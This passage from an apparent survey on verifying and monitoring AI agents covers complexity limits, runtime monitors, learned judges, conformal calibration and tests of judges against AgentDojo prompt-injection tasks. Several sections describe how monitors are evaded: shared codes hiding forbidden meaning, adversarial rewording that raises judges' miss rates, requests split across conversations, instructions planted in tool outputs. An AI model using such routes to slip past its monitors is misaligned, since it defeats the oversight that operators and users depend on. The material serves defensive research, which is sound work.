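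Gumbau Mezquita proves that under some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next change will preserve a safety property. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This does not follow, because the theorem rules out an algorithm that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular one. If an agent only ever changes the greeting in its letters, an engineer can prove that it will never print a card number, even though it keeps changing forever. The conclusion is more plausible for an agent that may rewrite any part of itself, since a proof about its current version does not cover later ones.

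*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) draws a narrower conclusion from a similar result. If an attacker can rewrite an agent in any way, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the altered agent will remain safe forever. But the paper shows that an efficient check is possible if the verifier considers only a fixed number of future steps.

### The cost of checking finite systems

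For finite systems, the question is how much more computation verification needs as the system grows. The basic problem for a ReLU network is whether any input in a given region produces an output in a specified set, such as the forbidden actions. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network once on that input, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds a violation or shows that there is none. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

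Verifiers now routinely settle the standard problems about ACAS Xu networks, even though each network has 300 ReLU neurons and each neuron can double the number of cases, allowing about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They do this by computing bounds that cover enormous numbers of cases at once.

NP-completeness means that, if P ≠ NP as is widely believed, every verification method will be slow on some networks. The proofs rely on networks built to encode hard logical puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them, though a trained network isn't guaranteed to be easy to verify either. Engineers find out whether a particular network is easy to verify by trying, and they can improve their chances by choosing a design that suits the verifier.

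Transformers can be much harder to verify. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified type in which each position in the text takes information from the single best-matching position instead of a weighted average of many. They proved that deciding whether such a network, used as a classifier, ever answers "yes" to any text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It is proven that no fast general method exists for EXPSPACE-complete problems, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only believed.

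The result depends on texts of unlimited length. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a small transformer can count up to

2 to the power of 2ᴺ,

where the size of the network grows only moderately with N. The shortest text that it accepts can be about as long as this number. For N = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. No deployed model can read such a text. With a context limit, anyone who proposes a text that the network accepts can prove it by running the network once, so the problem is no harder than the NP-complete ones. That can still be far too hard for a large language model.

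Limiting the number of steps has a similar effect on agents in a loop. Akintunde and colleagues show that it is decidable whether a property holds within the first k steps, even when the states contain real numbers. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. They also prove that it is in coNExpTime, meaning that if the property fails, there is evidence of the failure that a computer can check in exponential time.

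One example is an agent that crosses a small grid of slippery ice. It may slide to either side of the direction it chooses, and it must not fall into a hole within k steps. The software turns the network, the ice and the rule into a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, and a standard solver searches for a path into a hole. For a rule of this kind, the number of constraints grows only moderately with k, although solving them can still take exponential time. If the solver finds no path, the agent is proven safe for k steps, but not beyond.

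### Broader claims of impossibility

Agarwal's second barrier concerns evidence from a finite number of inputs and does not depend on Rice's theorem. In the paper's example, a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart. Agarwal concludes that a fast verifier that never certifies a misaligned system must reject some aligned ones.

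This argument is sound for testing a system from the outside, and it also applies to the statistical certificates for language models. But a verifier that can read the classifier's parameters only has to compare θ with 0.05. Similarly, the proof that a two-neuron network never outputs more than 1 covered infinitely many inputs without trying any of them. Agarwal's argument therefore does not apply to methods that analyse the weights. These methods are generally limited by the computation that hard cases require, which is the paper's first barrier.

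Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the much stronger claim that making AI safe through machine learning involves a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task. Yao argues that to teach a system a safety rule, they would need examples that mark the rule's boundaries in every context, and to produce these they would already have to know the complete rule. Yao concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical in the engineering sense.

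The argument assumes that a system can learn a rule only from a complete set of examples, but machine learning is meant to generalise from an incomplete one. The ACAS Xu networks are a counterexample to the conclusion, because they learned a safety-critical task and engineers could still state and prove important properties of them. Yao also claims that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which means roughly that a violation is easy to confirm but its absence may be hard to prove. That claim is closer to the established results, but it too concerns the worst case, and Yao assumes that a policy must be safe on every possible input.

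In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argues that any set of guardrails will miss some harmful prompts. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. However, the unprovable truths in Vassilev's proof have the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", and a guardrail can block the prompt without proving them. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful prompt through, even though it cannot prove these truths.

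## Which ethical constraints a runtime monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor watches an agent's run and can block a step before it takes effect. It is sound if every run it lets through satisfies the constraint, and transparent if it doesn't alter runs that already comply. A good monitor needs both properties, because it could be sound but useless by blocking everything, or transparent by allowing everything. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call a monitor with both properties an effective enforcer.

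Neither requirement depends on how the agent works inside. The filter for card numbers, for example, only has to decide whether the next character would complete a row of 16 digits. A proof about the filter covers every sequence of characters that could reach it, so the proof still holds if the company retrains or replaces the language model, or if an attacker takes control of it. The proof assumes that all the agent's output passes through the filter and that the agent cannot change the filter's code or memory.

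### What blocking can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out the limits of monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access to only one run, so the rule has to judge each run by itself. The monitor cannot allow a forbidden beginning that later steps might correct, because the program may stop before they happen. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it.

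One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops the program if the program tries to send a message in the second state. But the rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of getting a message out, so somebody has to find them all, including the obscure ones.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, "nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the resource" is a safety property because a breach occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gives exact conditions for when a policy is enforceable in that setting.

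A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. Any finite run can still be extended so that it complies, so a monitor that can only block actions never reaches a step where it can detect a breach. In another of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can block the provider from doing anything except delivering it, but the provider can still do nothing.

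### What holding actions back adds

Ligatti and colleagues studied more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if the actions had taken effect, and release them once the series is complete and acceptable.

Suppose a company requires a confirmation after every payment. An edit automaton holds each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the agent never confirms, the money never leaves the account and the rule isn't broken. Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a computer can check and that an empty run satisfies, as well as some liveness properties. Under each of these rules, an endless run complies exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far complies.

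Overlapping duties can prevent a run from ever reaching such a point. If each payment needs its own confirmation, an agent might proceed like this:

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first step there is always one awaiting confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues use a similar example, about opening and closing resources, to show that an edit automaton cannot enforce such a rule without altering some compliant runs. The automaton could release each payment together with its confirmation, but this would change the order of the actions. A company that doesn't care about the order could accept that.

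Withholding an action also fails when the agent needs an outside response to that action. For example, a monitor cannot withhold an email until the recipient replies to it. It also cannot withhold a payment until the confirmation is written if the confirmation must quote a reference number that the bank issues only after the transfer.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers agents whose tool calls take effect at once and for good. Ray's monitor, a gate, decides on each proposed action before it happens. If it blocks the action, nothing happens in the outside world and the agent can propose something else. Ray proves that for any constraint that at least one run satisfies, a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if

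- the constraint is a safety property, and
- the gate can recognise which finite runs have not yet broken it.

One direction of the proof is a construction in which the gate tracks the run so far and blocks any action that would break the constraint.

For the other direction, suppose the constraint is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run could still be continued into a compliant one. For example, if every payment must eventually be confirmed, an agent breaks the constraint by making a payment and then answering emails forever without confirming it. At each step, the actions so far are also the beginning of some compliant run, so a transparent gate must let them through. The gate therefore allows every action in a run that breaks the constraint, which means it is not sound.

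Ray also shows that a gate cannot enforce any additional constraints by replacing one action with another or deciding at random. Replacement can still be useful, because a safe substitute may serve the user better than a refusal.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the theorem's limit by changing the actions available to the agent. If a single tool makes the payment and sends the confirmation, and the gate blocks payments by any other route, no payment goes out without a confirmation unless the tool itself fails. Engineers can also enforce a stricter rule, but the gate is then no longer transparent. For example, it could block everything except the confirmation once a payment has gone out. That would interrupt agents that would have confirmed a little later, and the agent could still do nothing, like Schneider's provider.

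The gate's guarantee covers one step at a time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitors as the best at combining practicality with demonstrated safety improvements, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon.

This limitation matters when a series of permitted steps puts the agent in a bad position. For instance, an agent may promise a customer a £1,500 refund, then break that promise because the gate blocks the transfer under a daily cap.

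### Sorting ethical constraints by form

The table applies these results to seven constraints.

| Constraint | Logical form | Can a monitor enforce it by blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer at most £1,000 a day to any recipient | Safety | Yes |
| Send nothing after the customer withdraws consent | Safety | Yes |
| Follow every payment with a confirmation | Liveness | No, but holding payments back can work |
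| Rescue anyone in danger | Liveness | No |
| Treat equal applicants equally | Hyperproperty | Only with a record of other decisions |
| Never act with a forbidden intention | Depends on facts outside the run | No |
| Take the least harmful option available | Hyperproperty | Only relative to a recorded list of options |

To enforce the transfer cap, the gate keeps a daily running total for each recipient. After a £600 transfer, it blocks a further £500 to the same recipient that day but allows £400. The gate needs a trustworthy clock, and it counts two accounts as two recipients even if the same person owns both.

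The rule about consent needs only one bit of memory, but some component has to set that bit. A customer may withdraw consent by clicking a button or by writing "please leave me alone", and the gate can act on the written message only if a component has recognised it as a withdrawal. Ray's theorem takes such judgements as given. Ray uses separate, statistical theorems for judges that make mistakes.

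Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that records of agents' runs often lack the facts a monitor needs. They replayed recorded runs through monitors for five rules, each requiring an approval, consent or confirmation before a certain kind of risky action. In one run, the monitor correctly raised no alarm when an agent searched a database, read an entry and deleted it after obtaining confirmation.

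The monitor's temporal logic could express the rule about approvals, but the runs from AgentDojo, a widely used test of attacks on agents, contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. It caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have given the same results.

### Duties to act

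A monitor cannot rescue a person just by blocking an agent's actions. An edit automaton can also insert actions, but it would first have to determine which ones would save the person. A monitor that could do this would be a second agent, and its plans would need checking too. The NAO robot's planning module performed this function, but only for one experiment.

A duty to act becomes a safety property when it has a deadline, as in "call an ambulance within one minute of learning of an overdose". The monitor still cannot enforce it by blocking actions, because the minute passes no matter which actions it blocks.

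Engineers can do more if they attach the duty to something the agent already does. For example, "Every reply to a message about an overdose contains the emergency number" is a safety property that a gate can enforce if something recognises such messages. The gate can also replace a faulty reply with a prepared one, but it can't help the person if the agent never proposes a reply.

Blocking may even make a rescue less likely. For example, a limit on messages per hour could block the message that calls an ambulance. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no external effect, so it can never break a safety property. Ray says the theorem leaves out delays and retries, which matter to someone waiting for help.

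### Equal treatment

Nobody can judge equal treatment from a single refused loan, because equal treatment is a hyperproperty. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of permitted systems, where each system is the set of all its possible runs. Hyperproperties can express requirements that can't be checked one run at a time. One of the paper's examples is an average response time of at most one second over all runs, since whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

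Ordinary runtime monitoring cannot handle such requirements, as *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains. The paper presents monitors that compare runs, either side by side or one after another. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies monitors that also correct the system's output. It proves that if runs arrive one after another without limit, no algorithm can solve the enforcement problem for every requirement in the paper's logic, but it gives a method for requirements that are safety properties in the extended sense, meaning that finitely many partial runs are enough to reveal a violation.

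"No two applications with the same relevant data receive different decisions" is a requirement of this kind. A monitor can store every decision and compare each new one with the stored ones. If the lender approved the first of two matching applications and the agent proposes to refuse the second, blocking the refusal leaves the second applicant without a decision, so the monitor has to replace the refusal with an approval. The first decision then determines the decision on every later matching application. If the first was a mistake, the monitor will repeat it, because it cannot change a finished case.

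Coenen and colleagues also mention a method that runs several copies of the system. A lender could submit each application to two copies, with the applicant's sex changed in one, and release the decision only if both copies agree. This tests only the people who actually apply, whereas a network verifier would test all possible applicants. With a language model, the copies may disagree just because replies are sampled randomly.

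A monitor that enforces one constraint can also cause the system to violate another. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. Removing the first two choices makes the program always output the secret. Removing runs can never violate a safety property, but it can violate a hyperproperty. For example, a lender's monitor that blocks all large loans might widen the gap in approval rates between two groups, a disparity of the sort that fairness shields address.

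### Forbidden intentions

Some ethical rules concern the reason for an action. An agent writing to a customer may mention a deadline to help them or to frighten them. If the letter is identical in both cases, a monitor that reads only the letter must give the same verdict. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own monitors, which read messages, tool calls and results but neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning.

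Intentions are easier to examine in rule-based agents because their programs store goals and beliefs explicitly. The smart home, for example, could use its causal model to determine whether a bad consequence was a means to a good one. With a language model, engineers could add its written reasoning to the run the monitor reads. The monitor could then enforce rules about what the model writes, but those rules would constrain the model's intentions only if the writing reliably reflects what produces its actions.

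### The least harmful option

Dennis and colleagues verified the governor, and their theorem about it compares the chosen plan with plans the agent did not carry out. But a run contains only what the agent did.

Suppose a monitor records the same events at two airports: an aircraft's brakes fail, it turns left and some runway lights break. At the first airport, the aircraft could have turned onto an empty taxiway without causing any harm. At the second, there was no such route, and turning left was the least harmful option. A monitor that bases its verdict on these events alone must give the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot be right about both.

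Robotics researchers have met the same problem with shortest paths. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) explains that one run can show whether a robot reached its destination, but only a comparison with all the other runs that reach it can show whether the path was as short as possible. Optimality is therefore a hyperproperty. *Hyperproperties for Robotics* (2019) writes the requirement in the form

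there is a path π such that, for every path π′, π′ is no better than π.

Ordinary temporal logic has no way to express this, because its formulas describe one path at a time.

A monitor can enforce a weaker rule if the list of options and their violation labels are part of the run. "Never carry out a plan when the list contains a better one" is a safety property, since the breach occurs when the agent carries out the worse plan. In effect, the governor is a monitor for this rule. With a language model, the list would have to come from sampled candidates, and the monitor would enforce "choose the least harmful of these 32 letters".

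A separate planner could search for alternatives missing from the list. Finding a better one would be good reason for the monitor to block the agent's choice, but a better option may still exist even if the planner finds none.

Fixed limits on harm are easier to enforce than a comparison of the available options, but they cannot replace it. When the aircraft ran low on fuel, each of the three landing sites violated a concern of rank 4 or 5, so a monitor that banned both ranks would have blocked them all. A monitor that banned only rank 5 would have allowed the aircraft to land among the power lines, although the road was better.

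### Exceptions and duties after a breach

Many norms have exceptions, and some apply only after someone has broken another norm. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) examines how well temporal logic can express such norms.

No formula can fully express "it is obligatory that". Suppose a formula O meant "stopping at a red light is obligatory", and a run satisfied O exactly when the driver complied. The negation of O would then mean that stopping is not obligatory. This is only a permission, so no run can violate it, and every run would satisfy the negation. A run in which the driver stops would therefore satisfy both O and its negation, which is impossible.

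Temporal logic can still describe which runs comply, and a monitor needs only that description. The rule becomes "always, if the light is red, the car stops". Exceptions have to go into the condition, as in "always, if the light is red and no police officer is waving the car through, the car stops". Writing these conditions becomes laborious when norms have many exceptions or override one another.

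Neufeld and colleagues automate the work with an algorithm that uses a theorem prover to check whether each combination of basic facts breaks a norm. The resulting formula requires the agent to avoid every combination that does. The number of combinations doubles with each fact, so 20 facts give about a million. The algorithm also needs extra steps for norms about actions. Without them, it would class every situation with a red light as a breach, because the description of the situation does not include whether the driver is about to stop.

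Duties after a breach are harder. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a standard example about a cottage. The cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. By the sea, a fence is allowed and can be any colour. Leaving out the exception for the sea, the obvious translation is

always (no fence) and always (if fence, then white).

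The formula "always (no fence) and always (if there is a fence, it is white)" is logically equivalent to "always (no fence)" alone, because the second part is automatically true when no fence exists. Once somebody has built a fence, the whole formula is false whatever colour they paint it.

The duty to make any fence white is also not an exception to the ban on fences. Under the rule "No fence unless it is white", the owner of a white fence would have done nothing wrong. Under the original norms, a white fence is still a violation, but a lesser one than any other fence. The norms rank three outcomes (no fence, a white fence, any other fence), while a temporal formula only divides runs into those that comply and those that do not.

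Hatschka and colleagues use a form of logic programming in which rules can carry penalties at different levels of importance, and a solver finds the outcome with the least serious penalties. They tested it as a filter on moves in an "ethical" version of Pac-Man. The filter works because the solver can compare the few moves available to the player.

A simpler repair is to give each norm its own monitor. One blocks building a fence and the other blocks painting a fence any color but white, so the second is still useful when a fence already exists. Separate monitors do not help if the breach creates a duty to act. If an agent has sent a customer's records to the wrong person, the company may have to inform the customer, and a monitor cannot make that happen by blocking actions.

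### Checking the rules themselves

Before relying on a monitor, engineers want to know that its rules can have some effect. A rule whose condition can never hold blocks nothing. Ray proves that for sufficiently rich rule languages, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of rules forbids at least one behaviour.

The proof uses rules with two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero, which is enough to simulate any computer program. Ray builds a set of rules that executes one instruction of a given program each time the agent performs a "tick" action, and forbids the tick that would halt the program. The rules therefore forbid something if and only if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program. The gate can still enforce these rules, because it only has to execute one instruction at a time and check whether the program has halted.

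Ray also describes a restricted language in which the question is decidable. Counters can only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. Rules about individual recipients must consider each recipient separately. The language can still express the transfer cap, limits on daily actions, the ban on sending after consent is withdrawn, and a requirement to log in before gaining access.

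Two simplifications make the check possible. With a cap of £1,000 and transfers in whole pounds, all totals above £1,000 are equivalent, so the checker needs only 1,002 values, one for each total from 0 to 1,000 and one for anything higher. Each recipient's total is also independent of the others, so the checker can follow a single recipient. If a sequence of transfers breaks the cap for somebody, the transfers to that person are enough to break it. The check needs only a moderate amount of memory, but it may take a long time.

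Small extensions can put a rule outside this language. "Never pay supplier A more in total than supplier B" compares two counters that only rise, but their difference can rise or fall. A gate could enforce that rule with two running totals and one comparison, but Ray's method would no longer be guaranteed to determine whether a set of such rules ever blocks anything.

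## Monitors that rely on a learned judge

Ray uses the rule "never send personal data to an unapproved recipient" as an example. A monitor can check the recipient exactly by looking up the address in the company's list. It can also find some personal data, such as card numbers, by matching patterns. But "the woman at number 12 has started chemotherapy" is personal data too, and no simple pattern identifies sentences like it. To detect them, the monitor needs a judge, a learned classifier that estimates whether a message contains personal data.

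Most of the important words in ethical constraints, such as "harm", "deception" and "consent", are like "personal data" in this respect. Engineers can still prove that the monitor's code is correct, but the theorem guarantees only that no message the judge flags goes to an unapproved recipient, whereas with an exact test it would guarantee that no personal data does. If the judge fails to flag the chemotherapy, the monitor sends the message and the theorem still holds.

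With a judge, the monitor also loses one of its main advantages. The proof about the card number filter holds for any agent, but a judge's accuracy has to be measured on examples. That accuracy depends on what the agent writes, so it can change when the company retrains the agent.

The company can sometimes do without a judge by enforcing a stricter rule. "Send nothing to an unapproved recipient" implies the original rule and can be checked with only a list of approved addresses. But it also prevents the agent from telling a new customer the opening hours. A judge is worth using only if the benefit of the harmless messages it lets through outweighs the risk from the harmful ones it misses.

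### Why no filter for meaning can be perfect

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two main arguments that no filter can reliably sort a language model's messages by meaning.

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to messages that contain programs. Suppose an email includes a script, and a filter must block the email if running the script would print a customer's address. No algorithm can decide this correctly for every possible script. The argument has the same premises as the one about verifying AI systems, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real systems, which are finite. It also does not cover messages without programs.

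Glukhov and colleagues designed their other argument for messages of limited length. It starts from the observation that an encrypted guide to tax fraud is as objectionable as a plain one if the recipient can decrypt it. Suppose only four messages are possible, and the rule permits A and B but forbids C and D. A user and the model agree that A will stand for C, and B for D. A filter that receives A cannot distinguish whether it means A or C. If it has to stop every message that might carry a forbidden meaning, it must block A and B as well. They prove the general version, in which the only consistent filters block everything or nothing.

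This proof assumes that the model can apply any code it is given, that the recipient may know how to decode the result, and that the filter does not know which code they share. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes when following such instructions, but that a model able to run programs could avoid them. Many agents can now run programs. The assumption about the recipient is less realistic when an agent writes to ordinary customers, who have not agreed on a code with it, than when an attacker plants instructions in a document the agent reads and also receives the agent's emails.

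The proof also requires the filter to block every forbidden meaning. A filter that catches 99% of violations is consistent with the theorem and may be very useful. The result therefore rules out a guarantee based on the message alone, but it doesn't establish how well a judge can do on the messages an agent actually sends.

Glukhov and colleagues mention that restricting the model to a list of approved outputs can limit the problem. This turns the generative policy back into an enumerated one. An agent that can only send one of ten approved letters could still signal through its choice of letter, but a choice among ten carries very little information. They point out that such restrictions also make the model much less useful.

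Even a perfect judge of single messages could miss a violation spread over several. For example, three emails that separately mention a street, a date of birth and a diagnosis might together identify someone, though none does alone. Glukhov and colleagues describe attackers who request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. To detect this, a monitor would have to compare conversations, and it might be unable to link them to the same person.

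### Misses and false blocks

A judge typically gives each proposed action a score, and the monitor blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. In Ray's experiments, most of the judges were language models that rated from 0 to 100 how likely an action was to violate a safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial policy.

Such a monitor's miss rate is the share of violating actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. At a threshold of 80, a judge might miss 30% of violations and block 2% of harmless emails; at 50, it might miss 10% and block 15%; and at 20, it might miss 1% and block 60%. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the judge's ROC curve.

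Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen violating item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. But two judges with the same AUC can differ greatly at the threshold a company needs. Ray found this with three judges whose AUCs were all about 0.81. He recommends stating a target as a pair of rates, such as a miss rate of at most 5% and a false-block rate of at most 10%.

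The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, limits how far a monitor can improve on this trade-off. Each score has a ratio, which is the rate at which violating actions receive it divided by the rate at which harmless ones do. Blocking the scores with the highest ratios first gives the fewest false blocks for any given miss rate. Ray applies this to monitors and concludes that no rule using the same information can do better. A monitor can get past this limit only with more information, such as the earlier conversation or a second judge's score.

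How much a second judge helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of violations and the monitor blocks whatever either flags. The monitor misses no violations if the judges never miss the same one, and 10% if they always miss the same ones. If each judge also flags 15% of harmless emails, the monitor blocks between 15% and 30% of them.

False blocks usually far outnumber caught violations, because violations are rare. Suppose one email in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the monitor misses 10% of violations and blocks 15% of harmless emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it stops 90 of the 100 violations and almost 15,000 harmless emails. Only about one in 170 blocked emails is a real violation, so staff who review them may stop paying attention.

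### How misses accumulate

A low miss rate per action can still mean a high risk over a long run. If an agent proposes H violating actions, and the judge misses each with probability β independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

For a miss rate of 1% and 50 violating actions, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

This figure applies to an agent that keeps trying to break the rule, perhaps because an attacker controls it. If each of the 50 actions has only a 2% chance of being a violation, the risk over the whole run is about 1%. The figure also depends on the judge's errors being independent. An agent that repeats one message 50 times may get all 50 copies through or none, because the judge is likely to score them all alike. Whether or not the errors are independent, the risk is at most 50 × 1% = 50%.

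To keep this upper limit below 1%, the judge would need a miss rate of 0.02%. Under the formula for statistical certificates, establishing that rate with 95% confidence would require the judge to catch about 15,000 violating examples in a row. Few companies have that many realistic examples of their own agent breaking one rule.

### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from a limited number of examples and gives a guarantee that does not depend on how good the judge is. Ray uses the version from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues.

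Suppose a company has 99 emails that break the rule and wants to miss at most 5% of future violations. It has the judge score all 99, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest. When a new violating email arrives, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in this order. The monitor misses it only if it falls in one of the five places below the threshold, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with n violating examples and a target of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

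k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down.

A bad judge satisfies the same guarantee as a good one. If the bad judge gives many violations low scores, the threshold will also be low, and the monitor will block many harmless emails.

If k is zero, no threshold is safe enough and the monitor blocks everything. This satisfies the guarantee because a monitor that blocks everything cannot miss a violation. The method depends on having such an option, and *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies it to controller design, explains that the most cautious setting must meet the target in every case. A certificate alone therefore does not show that a monitor is useful, and Ray calls a certificate vacuous when its monitor blocks everything.

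For a target of 5%, the company needs at least 19 violating examples to avoid this. To keep the risk at 5% over a whole run of 50 actions, Ray divides the target by 50, which gives 0.1% per action and requires at least 999 examples. Ray could instead treat each recorded run as one example and count it as a miss if the monitor would have allowed any violation in it. Then 19 runs can be enough, but they have to be representative of whole future runs.

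### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only if the new violations are exchangeable with the examples, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may not meet this condition. For example, a monitor calibrated on complaints about broken kettles may have a higher miss rate once the company starts selling health insurance.

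The 5% is also an average over both the choice of calibration examples and new cases, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). A company whose 99 examples happened to be unusually easy to recognise may end up with a monitor that misses 8% of violations. The average can also hide differences between kinds of violation. If 90% of violations involve bank details and the other 10% involve medical information, a monitor that misses 2% of the first kind can miss 32% of the second and still meet the 5% target. The company could calibrate separately for medical information, but would then need enough examples of medical violations.

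People also have to decide which examples to label as violations. If the labellers do not regard a neighbour's illness as personal data, the monitor can meet its target while letting through every message that reveals one. The certificate concerns violations as the labellers understood them, so disagreements about what an ethical term means also apply to the certificate.

An attacker can break the link between the examples and future cases on purpose. Ray found that small changes to the text a judge reads raised the miss rates of eight of the eleven judges tested. Suppose such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold. Ray proves that the risk over a run of H actions, calibrated to a target of δ, is then at most

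δ + H × η.

With δ = 5%, H = 50 and η = 1%, the bound rises from 5% to 55%. The company can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if η is below δ/H, which is 0.1% here. It also needs proof that η is that small, and Ray lists how to prove this for reworded text as an open problem. Exact checks do not have this weakness, since a cap on transfers applies no matter how persuasive the accompanying text is.

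### Tests of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents that Kekatos and colleagues also used. Of these instructions, 97 were tasks from legitimate users and 35 were goals that attackers try to make an agent carry out. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models were not consistently better, although 132 instructions were too few to detect small differences.

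To calibrate the judges, Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. With a 5% target, the method needs 19 violations, but half of the 35 violations is only 17 or 18. Every judge therefore had to block everything, as even a perfect judge would have.

With a target of missing at most 10% of violations, a monitor using Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed about 1% but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. At this target, the formula sets the threshold at the lowest score of any violating example, so a single harmless-looking attacker goal is enough to make the monitor block most requests. With a 20% target, the monitor missed about 14% of violations, but the margin of error extended to 26%, so the true rate may exceed the target.

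Ray tried four targets for each judge, making 92 combinations. In 24 of them, the monitor blocked everything. In another 26, the miss rate was below the target even after allowing for the margin of error. In the remaining 42, the observed miss rate met the target, but the upper end of its margin of error was above the target.

These results probably understate how well judges can perform. The judges saw only the instruction, and some of the attackers' goals would be acceptable if the user had asked for them. Ray also had models from seven companies rate the items, and their ratings agreed more with one another than with the labels. The models may share blind spots, or the labels may reflect who gave the instruction more than how risky it looks.

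In another experiment, Ray used 123 pairs of cases with identical wording and the same proposed tool call. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user. In the other, it came from the output of a tool, which had no authority to give it. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell the two apart. When both judges were also given the source, one with 7 billion weights rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in only 15 and rated the rest equal.

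A monitor can also block few harmless calls when violations are easy to recognise. On 60 tool calls that Ray wrote or selected for the purpose, the 7-billion-weight judge with a 10% target missed about 6% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless calls. But the 3-billion-weight judge blocked 58% of harmless calls, and an even smaller one blocked every call.

A judge's performance on one kind of violation may not carry over to another. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in the set of 60 but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo. It blocked about 10% of the harmless items in each. A company therefore has to test a judge on the rule it wants to enforce, even if the judge was released as a safety filter.

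### When blocking changes what the agent does

All these tests used fixed lists of items, but in a real run the agent continues after the monitor blocks an action and may try something else. Ray therefore also ran a small open language model as an agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read.

| Monitor | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
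|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-weight judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-weight judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strict monitor stopped most attacks, but largely by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a monitor, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The drop in attacks under the lighter monitor was small enough to be due to chance.

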